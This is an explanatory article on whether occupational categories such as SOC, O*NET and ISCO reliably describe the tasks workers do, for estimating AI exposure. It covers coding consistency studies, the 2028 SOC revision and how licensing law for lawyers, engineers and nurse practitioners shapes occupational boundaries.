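# Are Occupations a Reliable Unit for Studying Automation?

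## What are tasks, jobs and occupations, and why does automation research rely on occupations?

An occupation, such as lawyer, registered nurse or civil engineer, is a category that groups similar jobs across employers. Governments use several hundred of these categories to count workers, record their pay and project employment ten years ahead, and economists who study automation have adopted them. Most estimates of how AI will affect work give each occupation a score for AI exposure, which is an estimate of how far AI could do, or speed up, its tasks. A high score is not a forecast of job loss, because a highly exposed occupation may shrink, grow or change.

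The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, dated August 2026, sorts 831 occupations into four groups, ranging from low to very high exposure. Everyone in an occupation falls into the same group, so a lawyer who spends the week in criminal court and one who spends it drafting leases count as equally exposed, even though AI may be far more useful to one than to the other. How much this matters depends on how similar the work within an occupation is, and on what researchers could use instead of occupations.

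### Tasks, jobs, titles and occupations

A task, such as drafting a contract, is a unit of work that produces some output. A job is the set of tasks one person performs for one employer, or in self-employment. A job title is the name an employer or worker gives a job.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics officially distinguishes jobs from occupations. Its 2024 guide, *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, describes a job as the work activities of one individual. The exact mix of activities varies with the size and organization of the workplace, and often no two people have the same one. An occupation is a group of jobs in which everyone performs certain defining tasks, "with minor variations, in different establishments". That the variations are minor is an empirical claim, and much of the dispute over occupations is about whether it is true.

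A public defender's tasks include interviewing clients in jail, reading police reports, writing motions to exclude evidence and questioning witnesses. Together, the tasks she does for her employer, the county, make up her job. A colleague may have the same tasks but spend most of his week on written appeals and very little of it in court. A task bundle is the set of tasks that one job combines, with the share of time each takes, so these two jobs have different task bundles.

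Someone with the job title Public Defender belongs to the occupation Lawyers, an example the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses to show how titles relate to occupations. The occupation includes many other titles. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search*, part of a federal database of occupations, lists Legal Counsel, Legal Researcher, Legal Arbitrator and Cyber Legal Advisor as alternate titles for Lawyers.

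A domain is a field of knowledge or practice, such as law, medicine or engineering, and it can include several occupations. Judges and paralegals work in law, as lawyers do, but their daily work is different. People often treat domains and occupations as the same thing in everyday speech, since a person who "works in law" is often a lawyer. Even within an occupation, not everyone spends the day on the domain's typical work. Legal Department Manager, for example, is another of the alternate titles for Lawyers, and that job presumably involves a fair amount of budgeting and hiring.

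### SOC, O*NET and ISCO

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the US government's official list of occupations. The White House's Office of Management and Budget owns it and requires every federal agency that publishes occupational statistics to use it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics chairs the committee that revises it. The 2018 version has 867 detailed occupations, nested in 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. Each detailed occupation has a six-digit code, such as 23-1011 for public defenders, where 23 stands for legal occupations. The first SOC, in 1977, had 662 detailed occupations, and the next revision is due in 2028.

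O*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of tasks, skills and working conditions. The department funds it through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. Its categories follow the SOC but split some occupations further. O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with data, and more than 56,000 job titles beneath them. The task list is the most important part for automation research. The current release of O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation, which is about twenty for every occupation with data. A task is "core" if at least 67 percent of respondents find it relevant and its mean importance rating is 3.0 or higher, and "supplemental" otherwise.

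O*NET has one task list for all lawyers. It includes filing appeals, gathering evidence for a defense, and drafting wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages and leases. Few lawyers can do all of that in a year, so a researcher who looks up the public defender's occupation will find some tasks that the defender has never performed. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), a filing with the Office of Management and Budget, acknowledges that the estimates help users tell occupations apart but need not capture every subtle difference between jobs in different industries.

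The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, maintains the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), the usual reference outside the United States. The current version, ISCO-08, has ten major groups and, at its finest level, 436 unit groups, such as lawyers (2611) and judges (2612). The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar, and sorts jobs by the level and specialization of the skill they need. National statistical offices either adapt ISCO or compile data they can convert to it.

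### The task approach to automation

Economists in the 1990s knew that industries which adopted computers also employed more college graduates, but this correlation did not explain what computers did that made graduates more useful. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed an answer that has shaped the field since. They viewed work as a series of tasks, from what they called a "machine's-eye" view, and asked which tasks a computer could perform.

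They divided tasks by whether people could write down the procedure. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. It is nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to program them, as with driving through city traffic. They argued that computers would replace workers in routine tasks and make them more productive in many nonroutine ones, including legal writing. Language models, which do not depend on hand-written rules, now draft legal text, so that classification of tasks is out of date. The method is still usable because it needs only some account of what machines can currently do.

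The model behind it is short. Output Q comes from routine labor L<sub>R</sub>, nonroutine labor L<sub>N</sub> and computer capital C:

Q = (L<sub>R</sub> + C)<sup>1−β</sup> · L<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>, with β between 0 and 1

The production function adds computer capital and routine labor together, which makes them perfect substitutes. The price of computing therefore sets the wage for routine work, and when that price falls, the wage falls in proportion. Firms then buy more computing, which makes nonroutine labor more valuable because it has more routine input to work with, and some workers move from routine to nonroutine work.

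Machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, so researchers have to infer what happens to an occupation from the tasks its members perform. Autor and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over many of a bank teller's functions but could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. Whether tellers as a group then lose out depends on what else the job involves and how much of it customers still want. Recent work on AI also starts from tasks. Bouquet (2026) argues that AI changes the productivity of particular tasks and does not affect occupations directly.

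To test their model, however, the three economists needed to know how many people did which tasks, and the data were organized by occupation. Labor Department examiners had rated more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 dimensions for the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O*NET's predecessor. Autor and colleagues combined these ratings into scores for about 450 broader census occupations and attached the scores to individual workers in census and survey records. They could then track how employment shifted between occupations. They also compared the dictionary's 1977 and 1991 editions to see how tasks changed within occupations whose names stayed the same.

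The study that founded the task approach converted task shifts into demand for education. Its model explained 60 percent of the estimated relative shift in demand toward college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998, and changes within occupations that kept their names accounted for almost half of that effect. That share is approximate because the dictionary used to measure tasks was imprecise and had limited coverage of service work. It also reflects how the typical content of an occupation changed over time, not how much its members differed from one another in a given year. Even so, the study found that a fixed list of occupations would have missed a large part of how computers changed work.

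### Why research returns to occupations

Automation research relies on occupations mostly because government data are organized that way. The federal government's business surveys report employment, wages and benefits by occupation. Its household surveys are the main source on the age, sex, race and education of the people in each occupation, and on the self-employed, whom business surveys miss. Official projections use the same categories. For instance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) reports expected employment growth through 2033 of 5.2 percent for lawyers and 1.2 percent for paralegals and legal assistants. The agency has since issued newer projections in the same form.

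There is almost no data by task. No federal series reports how many Americans draft contracts or how much they earn for an hour of that work. A National Academies report on AI and work lists the limited measurement of tasks among the gaps in knowledge, and notes that traditional statistics record earnings and skills by occupation and education. The shortage of data extends beyond tasks. Congress directed the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on the economy, including job loss and creation, and in spring 2026 nine senators from both parties pressed the bureau and other agencies to collect better data, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026).

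A researcher who has scored thousands of tasks for exposure must therefore combine the scores by occupation, usually by averaging, before comparing them with data on pay or employment. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) averages its task scores for each detailed occupation. But the government's records of continuing unemployment claims give only the claimant's major group, one of the 23 broadest categories in the SOC. For that part of the analysis, the paper averages the scores again within each major group, weighting every occupation equally. A public defender and a paralegal then have the same exposure score. Combining sources is awkward even at finer levels, because O*NET's occupation codes do not fully match those in the employment and wage data.

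Newer methods still depend on occupations. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, an index from November 2026, has a language model rate one task at a time, but the instructions for each task also include the occupation, its description, and O*NET survey results on working conditions, which are available only for whole occupations.

There is also a substantive reason to study occupations, which is that once jobs bundle tasks together, the same task can play different roles in different occupations. Autor (2026) makes this point in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides in which he asks whether it is enough to think of AI as automating tasks or whether economists need a richer notion of jobs. Legal research might be most of what a paralegal delivers, while a trial lawyer uses it to judge whether to settle. A tool that does the research would then threaten the paralegal's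 job and improve the lawyer's. Exposure scores capture this poorly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that all five of the sources behind its categories treat an occupation as a bundle of independent characteristics and don't account for bottlenecks or for tasks that depend on each other.

### The objection to occupations

Critics of occupational scores doubt that an occupation's label identifies a bundle of tasks. The label may instead reflect a field of knowledge, a license (legal permission required for certain work) or a custom. We can infer from the label "lawyer" that someone knows law and has probably passed a bar examination, but not whether that person argues in court, negotiates mergers or reviews leases. A paralegal may prepare the same lease under a different label. If that is the normal case, an average over everyone called a lawyer describes no real person, and two occupations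 with different scores may contain many people who do the same work. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), which scored tasks from job descriptions in the UK civil service, comes to the related conclusion that exposure is a property of the task bundles of jobs in particular organizations, and not simply of occupations.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the SOC as the kind of task-based classification the critics want, one that separates occupations by the work performed and not by education or certification. There are exceptions, such as the SOC's definition of physician assistants, which requires graduation from an accredited program. The international system, ISCO, also includes domains by design. The Maldives Ministry of Finance, whose national classification uses the same concepts as ISCO, counts the field of knowledge a job requires as part of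 skill specialization. Even a classification based strictly on work performed can be coarse, since the work that two lawyers have in common may take up a small part of either one's week.

### Two senses of "reliable"

A "reliable" unit can mean one to which workers are assigned consistently. Two clerks who read the same survey answer, or one clerk who reads it twice, should choose the same occupation code. The SOC comes with coding guidelines and a file of job titles that each match a single occupation, and both exist largely to make coding consistent in this way.

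"Reliable" can also mean that someone who knows a worker's occupation can say fairly accurately what the worker does and how much of the week each task takes. Measurement specialists would call this validity and reserve "reliability" for consistency. Automation research needs both, because an occupation's score is of little use if workers are misclassified or if correctly classified workers do different work.

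Jobs can be coded consistently even when the work under one code differs. The job titles Public Defender and Legal Counsel are always coded as Lawyers, although the first is a courtroom advocate and the second a corporate adviser. Inconsistent coding can be less of a problem. ISCO has separate unit groups for software developers and applications programmers, and clerks could easily disagree about where a given programmer belongs. If people in the two groups do much the same work, a wrong code will hardly change the estimate of that programmer's exposure to automation.

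## How do official classifications decide what counts as one occupation?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles*, an extract from the SOC's user guide, contains the SOC's two sets of rules. The committee that maintains the SOC follows ten classification principles to separate one occupation from the next, and clerks use six coding guidelines to decide which occupation a particular worker belongs to.

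### Work performed

The committee separates occupations by the work people do and, "in some cases", by the skills, education or training the work needs. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), which opened the current revision, calls the nature of the work the main criterion. Anyone who proposes a new occupation has to list its duties. The office also asks about education and licensing, but the committee uses the answers only where they help it understand the proposal.

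The SOC definition of each detailed occupation begins with a sentence listing required duties. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that everyone in the occupation must perform these duties, while a later sentence beginning with "may" covers duties that are common but optional. However, the required duties are often alternatives. The SOC defines lawyers as people who represent clients in litigation, draw up legal documents, or advise clients on legal transactions. A public defender who litigates and a mergers lawyer who advises on transactions both qualify, even if they share no duties.

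The definition of survey researchers also contains an "or", since they plan, develop or conduct surveys. But those are stages of one activity, and the same person often does all of them, whereas litigation and deal-making are separate lines of work that require the same training. The Office of Management and Budget notes that SOC definitions generally contain the minimum needed to decide which workers belong in an occupation. Reading them as descriptions of how a worker spends the week would be a mistake.

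### Jobs that fit two codes

Many jobs combine activities from several occupations, especially in small workplaces. The coding guidelines assign such a worker to the occupation that requires the most skill. Only if the skill requirements show no measurable difference is the worker assigned to the occupation that takes up the most time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of a sales manager who also sells. If managing takes more skill than selling, the worker belongs under Sales Managers, even if managing takes up few of their hours.

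Suppose a lawyer with her own practice spends ten hours a week advising clients and thirty on filing, billing and formatting documents. She is coded as a lawyer because that is the more skilled part of her job, and an exposure score built from lawyers' distinctive tasks covers only a quarter of her week. This rule is reasonable for coders, who rarely know how people divide their time. But it consistently leaves out the less skilled part of mixed jobs, so her thirty hours are not counted as clerical work.

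The rules for classifying supervisors depend on the occupational group. In the major groups that run from protective services through construction to transportation, supervisors get a separate code only if they spend at least 80 percent of their time supervising. A roofer who supervises a crew three days out of five is still counted as a roofer. In the professional groups, supervisors usually share a code with the people they supervise, on the grounds that they do similar work. A senior attorney who mostly reviews other people's drafts is therefore still counted as a lawyer. She moves to the management group only if her main work becomes planning and directing resources.

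The SOC gives apprentices the code of the occupation they are training for, while helpers have codes of their own. An apprentice electrician and an electrician's helper might both spend a morning carrying conduit and still have different codes, because only the apprentice is learning the trade. In this case, the SOC classifies workers by career path rather than by current tasks.

### What surveys can detect

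An occupation gets its own code only if its work is distinct and either the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect and report data on it. The committee sets no minimum size, because a small occupation concentrated in a few industries can be easier to find than a larger one spread across the economy.

The kind of survey also affects how finely a classification can divide occupations. In household surveys, people name their occupation and describe their main duties very briefly, and coders usually cannot ask them what they meant. In business surveys, coders can often contact the employer again, so they can make finer distinctions. But business surveys miss the self-employed, so an occupation made up mostly of self-employed people has to be recognizable from the few words people give in household surveys.

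The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *SOC Responses* shows how the committee applied these rules to the last revision. The committee received more than 6,300 comments on its 2016 proposals and gave a reason for each decision. Nineteen comments asked for a code for denturists, who make and fit dentures, and the committee refused because of the collectability rule. It rejected a General Surgeons category for the same reason, so general surgeons remain in Surgeons, All Other. It also merged fabric menders into a residual category for repair workers.

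These "All Other" categories make it harder to infer workers' tasks from their codes. The committee acknowledges in its principles that people in these categories may do a distinct set of activities. Work may lack a separate code because it resembles something already on the list, or only because surveys cannot distinguish it.

The committee also tries to preserve continuity, so a proposed occupation should be easy to match to the previous list. This lets researchers follow the employment of lawyers, for example, for decades. It also means that an occupation can keep its name and code while its tasks change, which is the kind of change Autor, Levy and Murnane measured.

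### Do official labels follow domains or tasks?

Under the SOC's sixth coding guideline, licensed and unlicensed workers who do the same work share a code unless the occupation's definition specifies otherwise. The SOC therefore does not automatically copy the boundaries in licensing statutes, and the critics' claim that labels follow domains is wrong as a description of the SOC's rules.

The committee's decisions mostly follow the same logic. It refused a commenter's request to split aircraft mechanics into three occupations by certification, citing the work-performed principle among other principles. It kept paperhangers separate from painters because their duties differ. It had planned to add sustainability analysts but dropped them, partly because much of their work overlapped with that of environmental scientists and technicians.

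The classification also spreads people who work in one domain across different groups. When commenters complained that the definitions of agricultural workers were too narrow, the committee replied that it groups occupations by their similarities and not by industry. Agricultural engineers are with the engineers, and people who teach agricultural science at colleges are with the teachers. Similarly, legal secretaries are in office support and law professors are in education, and the 2018 revision moved court reporters from the legal group to the media group, alongside captioners.

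Some evidence also supports the critics, because official classifications consider more than the tasks workers perform. Legal occupations, one of the 23 major groups, include lawyers, judges, paralegals and people who search property titles, who all work in law. Some definitions also include a credential, such as those for physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Nurse practitioners must be registered nurses with specialized graduate education, so a nurse without that education who examined the same patients in the same way would not meet the definition.

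When a commenter asked the committee to classify optometrists with physicians, it cited the work-performed principle but argued largely from credentials. It answered that optometrists are not medical doctors, and that ophthalmologists are the medical doctors educated and board-certified to treat eye illness and operate on the eye. Surgery is a real difference in work, but the two occupations also share a good deal of work, including eye examinations, and the committee did not compare their duties in detail.

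A commenter also proposed moving psychologists who provide health services into the healthcare group and leaving researchers in the science group. The committee said that it found no evidence that the two sets of work activities were distinct, and that it wanted to keep all psychologists together. As a result, clinical psychologists, who treat patients, are in the same major group as physicists and economists. The name of the field seems to have strongly influenced this decision, since it is hard to see what shared tasks would justify grouping therapists with experimental psychologists.

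The committee applies the work test strictly to proposed occupations, which must be sufficiently different from those already on the list. It has no comparable test for whether the jobs within an existing occupation are similar, and none of the ten principles limits how much the work within one occupation may vary. A broad category like Lawyers can therefore remain indefinitely, even under a rule that classifies by work performed.

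ISCO gives domains a more explicit role. It classifies jobs by four skill levels and by skill specialization, which covers the field of knowledge, the tools, machinery and materials used, and the goods or services produced. The machine and the material may be enough to determine a machine operator's occupation, while the field of knowledge is likely to matter more for a lawyer or an economist.

At the highest level of the hierarchy, however, ISCO relies less on domain than the SOC does. It puts lawyers among professionals and paralegals among technicians and associate professionals because their skill levels differ. An average over a major group is therefore a poor measure of legal work in either system, since it combines lawyers with paralegals in American data and with doctors and engineers in data that follow ISCO.

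### Lawyers, physicians and engineers

The level of detail also differs greatly between professions:

| Profession | Detailed occupations in the 2018 SOC | Unit groups in ISCO-08 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lawyers | 1 | 1 |
| Physicians and surgeons | 17 | 2 |
| Engineers | 18 | 10 |

The SOC's counts include residual categories such as Engineers, All Other. The SOC gives dermatologists their own code but keeps lawyers under a single code, even though lawyers greatly outnumber dermatologists, so the size of the profession cannot explain why lawyers are not divided. A likelier reason is that medicine has well-established specialties whose names people use when they describe their jobs. A dermatologist will probably answer "dermatologist" in a survey, while many lawyers will just answer "lawyer".

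More codes do not always give more information about tasks. The SOC divides engineers mainly by domain, such as civil, chemical or nuclear, but most of these domains involve design, testing, site inspection and project management. A civil engineer and a mechanical engineer who both run simulations all day may therefore have more in common with each other than with the site engineers who share their codes.

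Some medical specialties are defined by an organ, such as cardiology, or by an age group, such as pediatrics, and these labels leave much of the daily work unspecified. Radiology is defined largely by a task, interpreting medical images, so a researcher who knows that someone is a radiologist can make a decent guess about their working day. An exposure score is therefore more informative for radiologists than for lawyers, though both occupations appear as single rows in the same table.

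### How consistently do coders classify workers?

Even with a perfect list of occupations, someone would have to match workers to it. Researchers usually test this matching by collecting two descriptions of the same job and checking whether they lead to the same code. Mellow and Sider (1983), in *Accuracy of Response in Labor Market Surveys*, compared workers' answers in a 1977 government survey with their employers' answers. The two sources agreed on the broad occupational group for 81 percent of workers, but on the detailed occupation for only 58 percent.

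When a worker's and an employer's descriptions of the same job receive different codes, either of them may have described the job badly, or a coder may have misread a good description. Mathiowetz (1992), in *Errors in Reports of Occupation*, separated these possibilities using workers' answers and company records from a large manufacturer. The detailed codes matched about half the time when coders classified the two descriptions independently, but a coder who saw both side by side judged them to be the same occupation in nearly nine cases out of ten. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the coding.

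Coding errors cause more problems when researchers follow people over time, because two different codes for an unchanged job look like a change of occupation. Until 1994, the Current Population Survey, the main monthly household survey in the United States, collected and coded occupations from scratch each month. Polivka and Rothgeb (1993), in *Redesigning the CPS Questionnaire*, reported that 39 percent of workers appeared to change their detailed occupation from one month to the next. When interviewers read out the previous month's description and asked whether it still applied, the figure fell to about 7 percent.

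That method may miss some real changes, since it is easy to agree that nothing has changed, but this could hardly explain a gap of 32 percentage points. *Rising Occupational and Industry Mobility in the United States* (Kambourov and Manovskii, 2008) found a smaller distortion of the same kind in a long-running survey of American families. It compared codes that clerks had assigned year by year with codes assigned later by clerks who could see a person's whole work history. The year-by-year codes implied roughly twice as much movement between occupations.

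Software has made coding cheaper, but agreement is still much lower at the detailed level. *Computer-Based Coding of Free-Text Job Descriptions* (Russ, Ho, Colt and colleagues, 2016) tested a program called SOCcer on about 12,000 job descriptions from health studies. The program's first choice matched an expert's code for 76 percent of jobs at the major group level and 45 percent at the most detailed level. Language models can interpret free text much better than software of that period, but they still cannot recover what a respondent left out. Someone who writes only "manager" could belong to dozens of occupations. Such tests are also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because human coders disagree with one another and a program that differs from an expert may sometimes be right.

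For research on automation, these errors matter most when coders confuse occupations with different exposure scores. In a simple case, a researcher compares two equally large groups, one with high exposure and one with low, and coders put a share m of each group into the other. If the true difference in some outcome, such as wage growth, is D, the measured difference is

(1 − 2m) · D

With 20 percent of each group in the wrong group, the researcher would see only 60 percent of the true difference. Such errors make AI's effects look smaller than they are. Errors that follow a pattern could bias the result in either direction, for instance if coders tended to assign vague descriptions to more skilled occupations.

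### The 2028 revision

The next SOC could in principle deal with some of these problems, but the committee has proposed keeping the current rules. In its June 2024 notice, the Office of Management and Budget announced that the committee intends to retain all ten principles, all six guidelines and the 23 major groups. It invited proposals for new occupations and asked specifically about care workers and the people who answer emergency calls, two areas that Congress had raised. It also asked whether to combine production occupations with common duties, which would make that part of the list less detailed.

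Comments on the 2028 revision closed in August 2024. More than a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025), the committee was still reviewing them and doing its own research. The next formal step is a second notice with the committee's recommendations. The Bureau's *2028 SOC Revision* gives no date for that notice, but schedules the final structure for 2027 and its first use for 2028.

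According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the first notice in the previous revision came in May 2014 and the second came 26 months later, in July 2016. The same interval would have put the second notice for 2028 in August 2026. Meanwhile, outside pressure for particular codes continues. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Recognizing the Role of Direct Support Professionals Act* (2026), would require the Office of Management and Budget to consider a code for workers who support people with disabilities.

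After 2028, the office plans to consider revisions every ten years. If AI creates a new kind of work in 2029, or splits an existing occupation into people who supervise software and people who still do the work by hand, the change may not appear in the official list until 2038. Until then, coders will have to fit those workers into the existing codes, including the "All Other" categories.

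## How does licensing law fix the boundaries of an occupation?

When a legislature moves the boundary of a licensed occupation, it can make it an offense to do an ordinary task without a license, whereas nobody has to change what they do at work when the SOC committee moves a boundary. The two kinds of boundary often differ, since the SOC normally gives licensed and unlicensed workers the same code if they do the same work. Whether a label such as "lawyer" or "engineer" identifies a set of tasks in law depends on what the licensing statutes restrict.

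### Persons, titles and acts

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of occupational regulation. Licensing makes it illegal to do the work without a license, which usually requires passing an examination. State certification lets anyone do the work but reserves the title for people who meet the state's requirements. Registration requires workers to notify the state that they practice, but they need no particular qualification. In 1940 many states certified professional nurses but did not license them, whereas all states now do.

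In American labor statistics, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, "certification" instead means a credential from a private body, which gives no legal authority to work. State certification is a form of title protection, a term for any law that restricts who may use an occupational title, whether or not it also restricts who may do the work.

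A statute can define a person, a title or an act, and many define all three. One example is the law on unauthorized legal practice in the US state of Georgia, reproduced in CLINIC's *Georgia UPL Statute Summary*. It restricts the act of giving legal advice to one kind of person, a "duly licensed attorney at law". The same section bans everyone else from using the title "lawyer" or "attorney" in a way that suggests they are entitled to practice.

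A license's scope of practice is the set of acts the law allows its holder to perform. Because the scope is only an outer limit, researchers can use it to identify which tasks are closed to people without the license, but not to learn how license holders spend their time.

### Lawyers' work in Georgia and in England

Georgia reserves a wide range of tasks to lawyers. The definition of legal practice in FindLaw's *Georgia Code Title 15. Courts § 15-19-50* covers court work, conveyancing (the transfer of land and buildings), the preparation of any document that secures a legal right, and "the giving of any legal advice". It also covers any action taken for others in any matter connected with the law. Read literally, the definition includes a neighbor telling a tenant how much notice her landlord must give.

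Elsewhere in the United States, the definition of legal practice is often circular. Engstrom and Knowlton (2026), in *Unauthorized Practice*, quote a 1961 Arizona decision that defined it as the acts "which lawyers customarily have carried on from day to day". Rhode Island's statute is similar, according to a policy brief from Stanford Law School (2024), while Nevada and California forbid unlicensed practice without defining practice at all. A circular definition can't settle which tasks belong to lawyers, because it depends on what lawyers already do. Under such a definition, filling in even a simple court form for someone counts as legal practice if lawyers have always done it.

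These boundaries can also move while the task stays the same. In February 2024, South Carolina's Supreme Court held that trained volunteers from the NAACP, a civil rights organization, could advise tenants facing eviction without engaging in the unauthorized practice of law. Engstrom and Knowlton count nearly a dozen states that have relaxed their rules in the past five years to admit some nonlawyers. Texas nearly joined them but paused its plan in early 2025 after commenters objected that only lawyers have the education the work requires.

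Engstrom and Knowlton tested that objection against nearly a century of research and concluded that specially trained nonlawyers can provide high-quality legal help. This suggests that licensing law reserves for lawyers a good deal of work that people without law degrees could do well with the right training.

England and Wales start from the opposite default, under which anyone may provide a legal service unless the law reserves it. The Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities*, a page from the body that oversees legal regulators there, lists six exceptions:

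- appearing before a court
- conducting litigation
- preparing certain documents about property or court proceedings
- preparing probate papers, which people need in order to deal with a dead person's estate
- notarial work
- administering oaths

The *Legal Services Act 2007* restricts who may do certain "reserved" legal work. Giving legal advice is not reserved, and Schedule 2 also excludes preparing wills, powers of attorney and most agreements that are not deeds. Titles are protected separately, so anyone who falsely claims to be a barrister commits an offense even if they never do any reserved work.

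| Task for a paying client | Georgia (US) | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a tenant on her rights | Lawyers only | Anyone |
| Writing a will | Lawyers only | Anyone |
| Drafting an ordinary supply contract | Lawyers only | Anyone |
| Preparing the transfer of a house | Lawyers only | Authorized people, including licensed conveyancers |
| Questioning a witness in court | Lawyers only | Authorized people, such as barristers and solicitors |

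People with no legal qualification can write wills for a living in London, but they would break the law by doing so in Atlanta. An international comparison of AI exposure that treats will-writing as a lawyer's task therefore uses Georgia's definition of the occupation and would misdescribe part of the English market.

The English list is short, but the tasks on it are not always the riskiest. In *Mapping unregulated legal services*, a paper for the Legal Services Board, Violet and McCrone (2023) found that custom had reserved all six activities for particular professions before any statute did. They also cite an independent review that found no consistent risk-based reason for treating these six differently. In a house sale, the reserved part is preparing the documents. The UK's competition authority thought the larger danger was that nobody would properly check that ownership had passed,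 and it noted that handling the client's money is not reserved either.

Politics explains some of these choices. According to Legal Futures' *Covid-19 could herald reform of reserved legal activities*, the legal scholar Stephen Mayson traced the conveyancing monopoly to 1804, when Prime Minister William Pitt the Younger offered it to lawyers in return for higher taxes on their profession. Two centuries later, the government refused to reserve will-writing. Legal Futures' *Government says 'no' to will-writing regulation* reports that ministers accepted the evidence of harm to consumers but were not persuaded that reservation was the best remedy.

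The person legally responsible for a reserved task may not be the person who does it. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal decided *Mazur*, a case about whether law firm staff without their own authorization could carry out litigation work. *Mazur decision* (Crowther, Williams and Brain, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that such staff may perform any litigation task for an authorized individual who keeps responsibility for it. The law then treats the authorized individual as the one conducting the litigation. The lower court judge had distinguished supporting a solicitor from conducting litigation under a solicitor's supervision, and the New Law Journal's *Mazur no more as clarity returns* (2026) says his ruling had caused widespread uncertainty.

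Similarly, American paralegals may do much of the preparation in a case as long as an attorney supervises them directly. A law that reserves a task for one occupation is therefore good evidence of who is liable for the task, but weak evidence of who spends time on it, which is the information needed for an exposure score.

### Engineers and the word "engineer"

In the United States, a professional engineer is someone with a state license, which usually requires a degree, several years of supervised experience and two exams. States generally require a license for anyone who offers engineering services to the public and for the engineer who approves the plans for a bridge or public building. Most states exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer on its own products. Paul Spinden called this industrial exemption "the exception that swallowed a profession" in the title of a 2015 law review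 article. Under the exemption, someone who designs brakes for a carmaker can spend a whole career without a license, even though faulty brakes, like faulty beams, can kill people.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures are consistent with that description. In 2025, only 19.1 percent of workers in architecture and engineering occupations held a license, compared with 59.8 percent in legal occupations. The first group also includes architects and technicians, and the second includes paralegals, so neither figure is the rate for engineers or lawyers alone. Still, the license clearly covers only a minority of what people call engineering. Whether the work requires a license depends mostly on who the client is, so a licensed consultant and an exempt employee might run the same stress calculations in the same software.

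Because so many engineers have no license, the title has caused disputes. Mats Järlström, an Oregon resident who had trained in electronics in Sweden, worked out a new formula for how long traffic lights should stay yellow and sent it to the state's engineering board, describing himself as an engineer. The board fined him $500 for practicing without a license. In *Järlström v. Aldridge* (2018), a federal court held that Oregon could not ban unlicensed people from truthfully calling themselves engineers, though it could still protect the title "professional engineer". The court also allowed him to keep discussing his traffic-light theories in public, but the state could require a license if he did the same mathematics as part of a job or contract to time the lights.

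Canadian provinces have traditionally protected the title "engineer" strictly, which put them in conflict with the software industry, where it is used freely. Alberta's engineering regulator went to court to stop employees of Jobber, a software company, from calling themselves software engineers. It lost in 2023, and the province then changed its law so that software workers could use the title without a license. The dispute did not depend on whether Jobber's programmers did different work from people with other titles. A change in the number of Albertans with the job title "engineer" after 2023 might therefore reflect what people feel free to call themselves rather than a change in their work.

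### What a nurse practitioner may do alone

Health care, unlike law, is divided among many licenses. Engstrom and Knowlton point out that patients can see optometrists, podiatrists, midwives, physical therapists and several other practitioners, each with a license and a limited scope of practice. The scopes overlap, so more than one occupation may examine an eye or prescribe a drug. The separate licenses may partly explain why the SOC divides health work more finely than legal work.

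Nurse practitioners can do much of a family doctor's work. In most states they have full practice authority, which means they may diagnose patients, order and interpret tests, and begin and manage treatment without a physician's supervision. Other states require a physician's involvement for some of these acts. A nurse practitioner in Washington State may prescribe a blood pressure drug on her own authority, but in Texas she needs a written agreement with a physician before she may prescribe any drug.

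A nurse practitioner who moves from Seattle to Dallas keeps her training, title and SOC code, and she probably examines patients the same way. But she now has to arrange an agreement with a physician and take part in its reviews, and the physician has to spend time on them too. O*NET has one task list for nurse practitioners in all states, so it can't show this difference.

Supervision of registered nurses can be fairly loose. A Washington statute quoted by Engstrom and Knowlton lets registered nurses give medications, treatments and tests under a physician's "general direction", even when the task requires independent judgment. As with the litigation staff in *Mazur*, the law gives one person authority but lets another do much of the work, including some of the thinking.

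### How many workers hold a license

About 35.3 million employed Americans held a license in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or 21.6 percent of everyone in work. The share varies enormously between groups of occupations:

| Occupational group | Share with a license, 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 71.3% |
| Legal | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 48.3% |
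| Architecture and engineering | 19.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 8.9% |
| Production | 8.6% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% |

These figures come from a household survey that asks people about their credentials. Carollo and colleagues instead counted everyone whose occupation requires a license in their state, which gave 23 percent for 2020. The two measures could differ because some people hold a license that their current job doesn't require, and others work in licensed occupations without one. Since the results are so close, the estimate of the overall level is fairly secure.

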